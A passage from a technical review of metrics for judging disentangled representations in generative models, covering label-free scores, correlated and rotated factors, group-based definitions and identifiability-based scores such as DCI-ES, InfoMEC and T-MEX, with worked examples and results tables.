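2. Shuffle each code dimension separately across the images, and decode the results.
3. Train a discriminator network for 10,000 steps to tell the two sets apart.
4. Report 2 × (1 − accuracy), which is 1 if the discriminator is guessing and 0 if it is always right.

In practice, they draw each dimension uniformly from its range instead of shuffling, which worked slightly better. They describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

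The next table shows three label-free scores for the example codes and for a code that has lost colour information. The UDR scores again use plain correlations and assume that all seeds learn the same code. The PIPE scores assume shuffling, an ideal discriminator, and a decoder that produces a different image for every code.

| Code | UDR | PIPE | WSEPIN (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
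| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 1 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| Size only (s, constant) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The separate code does not rank first on its own in any column. The packed code has only one live dimension, so shuffling changes nothing and no disagreement is possible. Its WSEPIN score is twice that of the separate code because its one dimension holds all 4 bits. All three scores penalise the duplicated code, although it is perfectly modular.

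PIPE detects the rotated code because its dimensions are uncorrelated but not independent. If s+c is 6, both factors must be 3 and s−c must be 0, but shuffling can pair the 6 with any value of s−c. Nine in sixteen shuffled codes correspond to no real image. PIPE could not detect a rotation of Gaussian factors, because they would stay independent and PIPE would be 1 at any angle.

Estermann and Wattenhofer compared PIPE with labelled scores on three data sets, using 60 models for each. PIPE correlated positively with DCI, MIG and the FactorVAE score on all three data sets. UDR's correlation changed sign on the crude rendered version of MPI3D, and ModelCentrality did poorly on a coloured variant of dSprites. PIPE also predicted how well a second network learned to solve visual puzzles from the models' codes, about as accurately as the labelled scores did.

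Its weakness is a decoder that ignores the code. On the rendered MPI3D, the FactorVAE models drew the same picture for every code and averaged a PIPE of 0.99, with a MIG of 0.02. Estermann and Wattenhofer excluded these models and advise using PIPE only among models with an acceptable reconstruction error. Milder cases are harder to exclude. Their results for SmallNORB, which was not among the three data sets in the correlation test, show the same effect (ControlVAE is another VAE variant, and DAVA is their own model):

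| Method, averaged over settings | MIG | PIPE | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlVAE | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.0032 |
| FactorVAE | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.0101 |
| DAVA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0030 |

Among the first four methods, a higher PIPE score always comes with worse reconstruction and a lower MIG score. Only DAVA scores well on both metrics, and it is explicitly trained to fool the kind of discriminator that PIPE uses.

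*Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues, 2020) compares the shapes formed by sets of generated images. For example, images of a heart at a fixed size and all rotations form a closed loop, which has a hole, while images at a fixed rotation and all sizes form a line without a hole. The method fixes one code dimension at several values, generates a set of images for each value, and estimates the holes in each set. In a disentangled model, the holes should be the same for every value of a dimension. In an entangled model, they may change as the value changes, for example when a dimension that controls size starts to affect rotation too.

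The score rewards similar holes within groups of dimensions and different holes between groups. If it rewarded only similarity, a model that repeated one factor in every dimension would do well. A second variant uses labels and compares the generated sets with real ones. Zhou and colleagues found rankings similar to those of existing methods across ten models and three data sets. But many factors have the same topology. Horizontal and vertical position both trace out lines, and so do their sum and difference, so comparing holes alone cannot detect a code rotated in this way.

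### Checking label-free scores with labels

Most of this evidence is circular. Label-free scores are meant to work where labelled scores can't, or to avoid their faults, yet the main test for UDR, ModelCentrality and PIPE was correlation with labelled scores on artificial data sets that have labels. A high correlation suggests that the new score has the same faults as the old ones, and a low correlation could mean that it is either better or worse. Duan and colleagues recommend that anyone who applies UDR to a new type of model first run the same test on dSprites or Shapes3D. That shows whether the ranking works on the data set tested, but the failures of UDR on MPI3D and of PIPE on SmallNORB suggest that the result may not transfer to others.

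Performance on downstream tasks offers a partial check on these rankings, because it can be measured without defining disentanglement. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also reports that its label-free rankings correlate well with downstream performance. But the fairness test for UDR and the puzzles for PIPE used the same artificial images, and computing the fairness measure requires knowing the sensitive factor. The evidence also covers only a few tasks, and a code that suits one may not suit another. Researchers have since measured agreement between seeds in sparse autoencoders trained on language models, where the true factors are unknown.

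### Selecting with a hundred labels

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that choosing a model by looking at its traversals is already a form of supervision. As a compromise, they propose that researchers label a few images and report doing so. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, and one person could collect them quickly.

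"Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels" ranks 23,040 models, trained without labels on four data sets, by MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP computed from 100 or 1,000 labelled images. It then compares these rankings with scores from 10,000 new images. On dSprites, MIG and DCI with 100 labels correlated well with nearly all the full scores, except the Modularity score. SAP did much worse because it has to train a classifier for each dimension. On Cars3D, for example, those classifiers have to distinguish 183 types of car, which is more types than there are images when only 100 are labelled. Rankings from 100 labels are less stable than those from 10,000, as the earlier study had found, but telling good models from poor ones doesn't require an exact ranking.

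The labels didn't need to be accurate either. Locatello and colleagues tried three kinds of imperfect labelling: sorting every factor into at most five classes, replacing 10% of the labels with random values, and labelling only two factors. The first two did little harm, and the coarse classes helped SAP. Labelling only two factors hurt more, so they recommend labelling all factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

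Anyone who has 100 labels could also train with them. In a second experiment, Locatello and colleagues used 90 of the labels in training, with an extra term that ties each factor to its own code dimension, and kept ten for choosing the model. They then compared this with using all the labels for selection only, over random choices of data set and score:

| Labels | Training with labels wins, 100 labels |
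|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Coarse classes | 64.8% |
| 10% random | 67.5% |
| Two factors only | 50.0% |

Networks trained on the labelled images alone did worse than those that also used the unlabelled ones. A few labels are therefore more useful for training than for choosing a model, unless they leave out most of the factors. They also specify which factors count, which none of the label-free scores can do. Someone must still name the factors and recognise them in the images, so the approach can't help when the factors are unknown.

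## 2020 to 2024: correlated, rotated and circular factors

The factors in the standard data sets are independent, but those in most real collections are correlated. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and people with long feet tend to be tall. Many of the scores also assume that each factor should line up with one axis of the code and that its values lie along a line rather than around a circle. Researchers began to question these assumptions too.

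### A perfect code for correlated factors

The separate code (s, c) shows what correlation does to MIG. Suppose colour copies size half of the time and is random otherwise. Both factors still take each of their four values equally often, but they now match in 62.5% of the images, and each carries 0.45 bits of information about the other. The first code dimension is still an exact copy of size and nothing else. But because size now carries information about colour, so does the dimension. The gap for each factor shrinks, and

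MIG = (2 − 0.45)/2 = 0.77.

A perfect code for two factors s and c with the same entropy H has a MIG of 1 − I(s; c)/H. Training a better encoder can't recover the lost I(s; c)/H, since the true factor values would get the same score.

The other example codes react differently:

| MIG | Independent factors | Colour copies size 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
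| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

When size and colour are strongly correlated, MIG wrongly scores the rotated code well above the separate one. The sum s+c is then usually twice the size and twice the colour, so it is highly informative about both, while s−c is nearly always 0. SAP also wrongly scores the rotated code higher, with 0.80 against 0.36 for the separate code in the last column.

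Correlation affects modularity scores less. The separate code's Modularity score falls to 0.95 and then 0.67, while the rotated code's stays at 0. DCI disentanglement stays at 1 for the separate code because one dimension gives the exact size, so the colour dimension can't improve a regressor's prediction of it. Real encoders are less exact, and with them colour may improve the prediction. Correlation provably raises MCC, which averages the correlations between factors and their best-matching dimensions.

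The simplest remedy is to compute the score on a sample in which the factors vary independently. This is easy with dSprites but can be hard with a collection of photographs, which may contain hardly any tall people with short feet.

### What networks learn from correlated images

Correlation also affects training. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied this by drawing two factors of a standard data set from the distribution

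p(v_1, v_2) ∝ exp(−(v_1 − αv_2)² / 2σ²),

where α matches the two factors' ranges. The other factors stayed independent. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation, and they used 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 (as a share of the range), plus the independent case. They made five such data sets from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, and trained the six methods from Locatello and colleagues' study on them. This gave 2,880 models without labels, and a further 1,380 with weak supervision brought the total to 4,260.

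They also proved, under some assumptions, that a VAE can fit correlated data better by entangling the correlated factors. Its prior treats the code dimensions as independent, so if foot length and height each had their own dimension, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. In one Shapes3D experiment, large objects tended to appear at large viewing angles. With σ = 0.2, the model with the best DCI score out of 180 mixed size and angle in both of the dimensions it used for them. One dimension moved along the correlation, so that size and angle changed together, and the other moved across it. This pair of dimensions is close to the rotated code. In the best model for σ = 0.7, the mixing was no longer visible.

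The usual scores did not show the problem. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend with correlation strength in any of them, whether the test images came from the correlated or the independent distribution. They attribute this partly to averaging, because only one of the 15 pairs formed by Shapes3D's six factors was correlated. When they computed the scores on the two correlated factors alone, DCI disentanglement tracked the entanglement, but the others showed a weak trend or none. The table above suggests one reason for MIG's result: the rotated code's MIG rises when the test data are correlated.

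The measure that did show it was pairwise. It uses the graph method from Locatello and colleagues' study and takes the threshold at which two factors separate as their entanglement score, so higher is worse. These are the averages over 180 models, based on tree importances:

| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
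| Shapes3D, median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of the other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, the two joints of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D, median of the other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The correlated pair's score is clearly much higher only on Shapes3D, although Träuble and colleagues describe it as substantially higher on all the data sets. With mutual information in place of tree importances, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.34 on dSprites but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on MPI3D, where the two joints were evidently hard to separate even without correlation. Mutual information is also weaker evidence here, because on correlated images it would link the two factors even in a perfect code.

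Weak supervision largely solved the problem on Shapes3D. The models trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without a label for which one, and many reached a perfect DCI score even with σ = 0.2.

### From correlated training to independent tests

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues went further and correlated up to three pairs of factors at once, or tied one factor to all the others. They then computed DCI disentanglement on independent test images, so that any drop had to come from the learned code and not from the test data. The table gives the median scores for β-VAE:

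| Correlation in the training data | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | not possible | 0.12 |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Correlating a single pair of factors made no difference to the score on Shapes3D but lowered it by more than two thirds on dSprites. The effect also depends on which pair is correlated. On MPI3D, correlating camera height with background colour lowered the score to 0.16, while correlating the arm's two positions lowered it only to about 0.24, which fits the small effect Träuble and colleagues found for the same two factors.

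Roth and colleagues argue that training should not ask for independent dimensions at all. It should only ask that every combination of values be possible, however rare. A cow on sand is unusual, but a model should have a place for it. Their penalty works on two code dimensions at a time:

1. Take the values of both dimensions in a batch of images and form every possible pairing of them.
2. For each pairing, measure the distance to the nearest pair of values that really occurs.
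3. Penalise the largest of these distances.

Unless the correlation is perfect, the separate code satisfies this because all sixteen combinations still occur. The rotated code fails because a sum of 6 never occurs with a difference of 3.

Adding the penalty to β-VAE raised the Shapes3D score from 0.71 to 0.91 when the factors were uncorrelated, and from 0.38 to 0.64 when one factor was tied to all the others. On MPI3D, the best results came from dropping β-VAE's own penalty. The settings were tuned separately for each kind of correlation, which presumably required labels, so an untuned model may gain less.

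In another experiment, Roth and colleagues also varied the correlation in the test data and used boosted trees to predict the factor values from the codes. Accuracy fell most when the training data were strongly correlated and the test data were not. The new penalty also helped most in those cases and hardly at all when training and test data were similar. If better disentanglement caused the gain, its benefit may not show up in most tests, because they use the same distribution for training and testing.

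### Are the axes the point?

The networks trained on correlated images learned rotated codes. A linear model can undo the rotation completely, but the scores still fall, at very different rates depending on the metric. The next table shows how rotation changes the scores of a perfect code for two independent factors with equal variance. SAP uses R², and DCI uses the weights of a linear regression without a penalty.

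| Rotation | SAP | DCI disentanglement | Linear prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAP equals the cosine of twice the rotation angle, so it barely changes for small rotations. DCI is based on entropy, which is sensitive to small shares of importance, so a 10° rotation lowers the score by more than half. A researcher using SAP could therefore reasonably report that a slightly rotated code is nearly perfect, while one using DCI could report that the same code is badly entangled.

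Some researchers see the choice of axes as a convention. Carbonneau and colleagues, for instance, think a good metric should ignore rotation. Part of the evidence from Träuble and colleagues supports this view. Their best Shapes3D model could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination that had almost no chance of appearing in its training data. The codes for these images extended the tilted grid formed by the training images, which suggests that the model had encoded both factors, but at an angle to its axes. A linear regression with only 100 labelled images mostly realigned the two dimensions with the factors, lowering the pair's entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. This correction failed for some models in which other dimensions were also involved, and for factors without a natural order, such as colour.

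For others, the axes are the whole point, because people and programs often use one dimension at a time. Roth and colleagues give the example of a prediction that depends on only a few of the factors. With a separate code, methods that select features, such as a lasso or a shallow decision tree, can keep the relevant dimensions and drop the rest. With the rotated code, predicting size takes both dimensions in exactly equal parts. If a model learns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, its prediction becomes

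0.6(s+c) + 0.4(s−c) = s + 0.2c,

and colour influences the result. When colour and size are correlated in the training data, such an error is easy to make and hard to notice.

Träuble and colleagues also considered the case where one of the correlated factors is a protected attribute such as sex. Predictions of the other factor became more unfair as the correlation grew. Weak supervision, which aligned the factors with the axes, made this increase much smaller.

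The disagreement is largely about who will use the code. Someone with labels and a linear model can ignore the axes, but these methods were originally meant for learning without labels, where the user doesn't know which rotation to undo. Reporting both an axis-based score and the error of a linear predictor helps both kinds of user, because a low score with a low error suggests the code is only rotated or otherwise linearly mixed.

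### Angles and groups of dimensions

A single dimension cannot continuously encode a circular factor, such as an object's rotation, without taking the same value at two different angles, because it has to return to its starting value after a full turn. Using both the sine and cosine of the angle avoids this problem, but MIG gives that encoding a score of 0.

In 2018, Higgins and other colleagues proposed a definition that allows for this by describing transformations instead of factor values. One can turn an object or shift its hue, repeat the change and undo it. Mathematicians call a collection of such transformations a group. A code is linearly disentangled with respect to several groups if:

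- the code space splits into subspaces, one for each group
- each transformation acts on its own subspace as a matrix and leaves the other subspaces alone
- changing an image and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matrix.

In symbols, the last condition is h(g·x) = ρ(g)·h(x), where h is the encoder, g is the transformation and ρ(g) is its matrix. A subspace can have any number of dimensions and need not align with the axes, so rotating the whole code doesn't affect whether it meets the conditions.

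Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned this definition into a score, D_LSBD. The idea is to undo each known transformation in the code. If an object has turned by 90°, turning its code back by the matching amount should give the code of the original image, and the score measures how far the results scatter. For circular factors, the calculation has four steps:

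1. Encode every combination of transformations. For each factor, subtract the average code over all its values while the other factors stay the same, which leaves only the changes due to that factor.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these codes vary most.
3. Turn each code back by its known angle times a whole number ω, and compute the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Try values of ω from, say, −10 to 10 and keep the smallest result.
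4. Average over the factors. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

For the pair (cos θ, sin θ), rotating back by θ always gives (1, 0), so the score is 0. If a code stores the angle as a single number, scaled to the same average squared length, the score is 1 − 3/π², or about 0.70, even with the best ω. MIG ranks these two codes in the opposite order.

A code that is the same for every image also satisfies the definition, so D_LSBD needs a second measure to check that the factors are present. Computing it also requires knowing the transformations in advance, and the published calculation covers only circular ones. Tonnaer and colleagues did not use it on the standard data sets, which have no clear group structure.

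They tested it on images with two circular factors of 64 values each, such as an arrow that turns and changes hue. Their own model, LSBD-VAE, stores each factor on a circle and learns from some image pairs labelled with the transformation between them. The arrow results below are averages over ten runs, with 768 labelled pairs for LSBD-VAE:

| Score | Ordinary VAE | LSBD-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| D_LSBD (lower is better) | 1.32 | 0.00 |
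| β-VAE score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Modularity score | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| MIG | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The perfect D_LSBD is unsurprising, since the training objective includes a simplified version of the score. Among the older scores, the codes do well on three of the four for modularity and fail on the two for compactness, as one would expect if each factor occupies two dimensions. High values on the older scores do not guarantee a good D_LSBD, since the ordinary VAE gets 1.00 and 0.96 on two of them but has a poor D_LSBD.

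Tonnaer and colleagues write that LSBD-VAE matches or beats the older methods on the β-VAE, FactorVAE and Modularity scores, but on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, LSBD-VAE had a Modularity score of 0.80, against 0.99 for the ordinary VAE. For that dataset, LSBD-VAE's code had a circle for the rotation and five ordinary dimensions for the object's identity, and D_LSBD was computed only for the rotation.

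No method scored above 0.03 on MIG or SAP on any of the five data sets. The two-dimensional codes may not be the only cause of the low SAP scores. The software library's linear classifiers have to predict one of 64 values from a single dimension, which would work badly even for a code with one dimension per factor.

The DCI result of 0.39 also looks too low for codes that keep the factors apart. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute it to the boosted trees, which predict circular factors poorly and so spread importance over too many dimensions. The number of values each factor takes probably matters too, since DCI was much higher in a similar experiment with far fewer values. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, used a disc that moves in steps across a square and reappears on the opposite side when it reaches an edge,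 so each coordinate is circular and has only about seven positions. They tested ForwardVAE, an earlier model that is given the direction the disc moved and learns a matrix for each move. Its DCI disentanglement was 0.96, compared with 0.22 for β-VAE, but its MIG of 0.02 was the lowest of the seven models.

Painter and colleagues proposed two scores that avoid this problem. Factor leakage extends MIG by counting a factor's information in all the dimensions instead of the two most informative, so a factor encoded in two dimensions is penalized less than one spread over the whole code. The independence score compares the directions in which the code moves when different factors change. For two factors, it is 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between a move caused by one and a move caused by the other, taking the lowest value over the possible moves.

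On the example codes, rotation does not change the independence score. In the rotated code, a step in size moves the code by (1, 1) and a step in colour moves it by (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the score is 1, the same as for the separate code. In the packed code, both steps move the first dimension, and the score is 0. Across the trained models, the independence score correlated strongly with DCI disentanglement (0.86) and the Modularity score (0.85), but weakly with SAP (0.29) and MIG (0.18).

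Because the subspaces need not follow the axes, ordinary VAEs might have learned the right structure in a rotated form that the older scores can't detect. Painter and colleagues tested this by searching for a suitable change of axes along with the matrix for each move, then predicting the code after the move. ForwardVAE's prediction error was 5% of the typical distance between codes, while the six ordinary models' errors ranged from 16% to 61%. The choice of axes alone therefore doesn't explain the ordinary models' low scores on these images.

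## 2022 to 2026: scores tied to identifiability theory

Whether a rotated code counts as a failure depends on who will use it, and most scores have an implicit answer built in. Identifiability theory makes the choice explicit. Its theorems state that if the data meet certain assumptions, a method recovers the true factors up to a specified set of harmless changes. The assumptions avoid the impossibility theorem for unlabelled images, for example by using the order of frames in a video. Testing such a result in an experiment requires a score that ignores the harmless changes and penalises all others.

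Three sets of harmless changes are standard:

| Harmless changes | Example for the factors (s, c) | Score that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (−2c, s) | MCC with ordinary correlation |
| Reordering and any one-to-one curve per factor | (c³, s) | MCC with rank correlation |
| Any linear mix that can be undone | (s+c, s−c) | linear R² |

The second and third sets both contain the first, but neither contains the other. A theorem that allows linear mixes therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on a metric designed for the second set, and a low score wouldn't refute the theorem.

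Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which looks for factors that may influence one another. MCC appeared in 25, R² in nine and DCI in two. Some of the others had no standard metric.

### MCC and linear R²

The mean correlation coefficient, MCC, pairs every factor with a different code dimension and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs:

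MCC = (1/K) max_π Σ_k |Corr(v_k, z_π(k))|,

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The matching step matters when two factors compete for the same dimension, as in this table of correlations:

| | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both factors correlate best with z_1, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing z_1 with size leaves colour with a correlation of 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Pairing it with colour leaves size with 0.8, for an average of 0.8. MCC uses the higher average, 0.8. With many factors, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

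The choice of correlation determines which nonlinear transformations of a factor lower the score. If a factor has a Gaussian distribution and the code stores its cube, the Pearson correlation between them is 0.77, but the Spearman correlation is 1 because cubing doesn't change the order of the values.

Linear R² uses a linear regression to predict each factor from the whole code, with no matching step, whereas SAP predicts each factor from one dimension. The score is the average share of variance the regression explains. The separate and rotated codes both get 1, which is right only if linear mixes are harmless.

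### What perfect DCI scores guarantee

DCI comes from work on disentanglement, but Eastwood and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is connected to identifiability. Suppose a code has as many dimensions as there are factors. A disentanglement score of 1 means each dimension matters for only one factor, and a completeness score of 1 means each factor depends on only one dimension. If both scores are 1, the importance matrix has a single 1 in every row and column. If informativeness is also perfect, each factor is a function of only its own dimension.

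With a linear predictor, this means the code equals the factors up to order and sign, once all variables have unit variance. With a nonlinear predictor, the code can also differ by a one-to-one function of each factor. The nonlinear result also requires that the predictor be smooth and invertible, and that it ignore any dimension with an importance of 0.

The second condition is easy to violate. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues measured importance with SAGE, which averages a dimension's contribution to accuracy. A dimension that helps on some images and hurts on others could get an importance of 0 even though the network uses it. Random forests' built-in importance scores don't have this problem, but forests are not invertible, so the theorem doesn't cover them either.

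The result also applies only to perfect scores, which trained networks don't reach, so it guarantees nothing about a disentanglement score of 0.9. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues define near-identifiability up to an error tolerance because they consider exact recovery unrealistic for modern models. They also distinguish consistency between training runs, which UDR relies on, from agreement with the true factors.

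### Explicitness and size

Eastwood and colleagues added two scores to the framework, which they call DCI-ES. The first, explicitness, measures how powerful a predictor has to be to get the factors out of the code. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a family of predictors and a list of increasing capacities, such as tree depths from 1 to 32.
2. Train a predictor at each capacity and record its error on new data. The result is the loss-capacity curve.
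3. Measure the area between this curve and the lowest error the code ever reaches, up to the capacity where it reaches it.
4. Divide by the area of a triangle that stands for a steady decline from a trivial predictor's error to the best possible error, and subtract the result from 1.

For example, suppose the capacities are 1, 2 and 3, the errors are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and a trivial predictor's error is 1. The area under the curve is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the triangle's area is 1, so explicitness is 1 − 0.35/1 = 0.65. A code has an explicitness of 1 if the simplest predictor does as well as any other.

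That rule also gives 1 to pure noise, because adding capacity doesn't help. Explicitness is therefore meaningful only when read alongside informativeness. The other new score, size, is the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions, so the duplicated code gets 0.5.

These are the results with neural network predictors on the photographs in MPI3D, where 1 is the best value for every score:

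| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor values with noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Factor values, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| Pretrained image classifier | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.001 |

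The linearly mixed labels are almost maximally entangled, but they are perfectly explicit when measured with a linear predictor, because it can undo the mixing. With a random forest, which recovers the labels less easily, their explicitness is 0.72. The β-VAE is three times as disentangled as the VAE but hardly more explicit, so disentanglement and explicitness are at least partly separate.

Explicitness is a score of how easy a code is to use, so it is odd that raw pixels score higher than either VAE. Longer codes generally score well. Autoencoders with 10, 100 and 500 dimensions scored 0.72, 0.90 and 0.93. This is partly because even a linear predictor has more parameters when the code is longer, and the capacity scale counts only parameters beyond those of the linear predictor. The ranking of the pixels also changed when Eastwood and colleagues switched from a logarithmic capacity scale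 to a linear one, though the other rankings mostly stayed the same.

They then tested whether explicitness predicts performance on other tasks. They trained 30 models with 10 or 50 dimensions and tested each on 14 tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a weighted sum of the factors, and seven were to predict whether a factor was above its median. For each task, they used simple predictors that took the code as input, either linear models or forests of limited depth.

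| Correlation with task performance | Linear | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Informativeness | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because explicitness is high when a simple predictor can recover the factors, and the tasks require a simple predictor to recover sums and thresholds of the same factors. With forests, disentanglement does nearly as well as explicitness, and slightly better by rank correlation (0.81 against 0.78). Locatello and colleagues' results on Shapes3D had also suggested that trees benefit more from separated factors than linear models do.

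### InfoMEC: mutual information without bins

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfoMEC to replace DCI with a metric less sensitive to settings. DCI depends on tree depth and is slow to compute, and both problems get worse as codes grow. InfoMEC estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring samples, without using trees or bins. Its three parts are InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness.

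For InfoM, write m_jk for the information between dimension z_j and factor v_k, divided by the factor's entropy. Each dimension's ratio is its largest entry divided by the sum of its entries, and

InfoM = (average ratio − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The ratio depends on every entry, as DCI's entropy does, while a gap depends only on the two largest. A dimension with entries of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 has the same gap as one with 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but their InfoM values are 0.56 and 0.20. InfoC is the same ratio computed for each factor across the dimensions. InfoE measures how much a linear predictor reduces the uncertainty about each factor, and for continuous factors it equals linear R².

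Like the Modularity score, InfoM can count a nearly empty dimension as perfectly modular. Hsu and colleagues remove dimensions whose range is less than a twentieth of the largest range, but this doesn't remove a dimension that is mostly noise but has a wide range.

They tested InfoMEC along with their own model, QLAE, an autoencoder in which every dimension can take only ten learned values. All codes had twice as many dimensions as there were factors. The table averages four data sets, including Shapes3D and MPI3D, and the DCI columns use forests:

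| Model | InfoM | DCI disentanglement | InfoE | DCI informativeness | InfoC | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Across all models, the rank correlation between the two frameworks was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. For compactness, both VAEs score higher than QLAE under InfoC, but QLAE scores far higher than both under DCI completeness. Hsu and colleagues favor InfoC because the VAEs' training penalty in effect rewards compactness, but this reasoning is based on what the models were expected to learn, not on a check of what they learned.

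The comparison isn't quite even, either. QLAE's ten values per dimension allow exact counting, whereas the continuous codes need the neighbour-based estimate.

### T-MEX: testing for leaks between related factors

When factors influence one another, a code that holds one of them also predicts the others. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, worked this out for two factors with v_2 = a·v_1 + noise. A dimension that copies v_1 exactly explains

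a²Var(v_1) / (a²Var(v_1) + Var(noise))

of the variance of v_2. If a is 1 and the noise has a quarter of v_1's variance, that is 0.8, although the dimension contains nothing about v_2 beyond what v_1 implies. R² measures whether one can predict a factor, and with related factors this no longer shows whether the code has isolated it.

Their alternative, T-MEX, is a count of errors:

1. Write down which factors each code dimension should depend on, according to the theorem or the intended use.
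2. For each factor and dimension, run a statistical test of whether they are still related once all the other factors are known.
3. Count the pairs for which the test disagrees with the expectation.

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. In the example, v_2 has no relation to the dimension once v_1 is known, so the test should find no leak. Even a perfect code can score slightly above 0, because with a 5% false alarm rate and two pairs that should be unrelated, the expected count is up to 0.1. Joshi and colleagues describe T-MEX as based on interventions, but it only needs labelled samples.

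Yao and colleagues tried this on a simulated problem in causal inference. The aim was to estimate the effect of one variable on another while correcting for v_1, a hidden cause of both. The code was supposed to contain v_1 and neither of two related factors. They compared a well-trained model, an undertrained one and a copy of the first with the other factors deliberately mixed in:

| Code | T-MEX | R² for v_1 | R² for v_2 | R² for v_3 |
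|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The good code has R² values of 0.75 and 0.80 for factors it should not contain, higher than those of the deliberately mixed code. T-MEX clearly identifies the good code, and the error in the estimated effect also varied with the T-MEX score, but the comparison included only three models.

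A second experiment used videos of ants in groups of three, some of them exposed to a pathogen. Yao and colleagues scored 2,400 models that classify whether ants are grooming each other, and kept those that were more than 80% accurate. Models with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the pathogen's effect than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). With so many models, a small difference can produce a p-value that low, so the result supports a weaker claim than the "strong correlation" they report.

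T-MEX also treats every leak alike, whatever its size, because its tests only show whether a relation was detected. With enough samples, a test will detect even a negligible relation, so a nearly perfect code can score worse as the sample grows.

### The four codes

The table uses exact values and treats the factors as numbers. For T-MEX, each dimension is expected to carry one factor, and copies are allowed.

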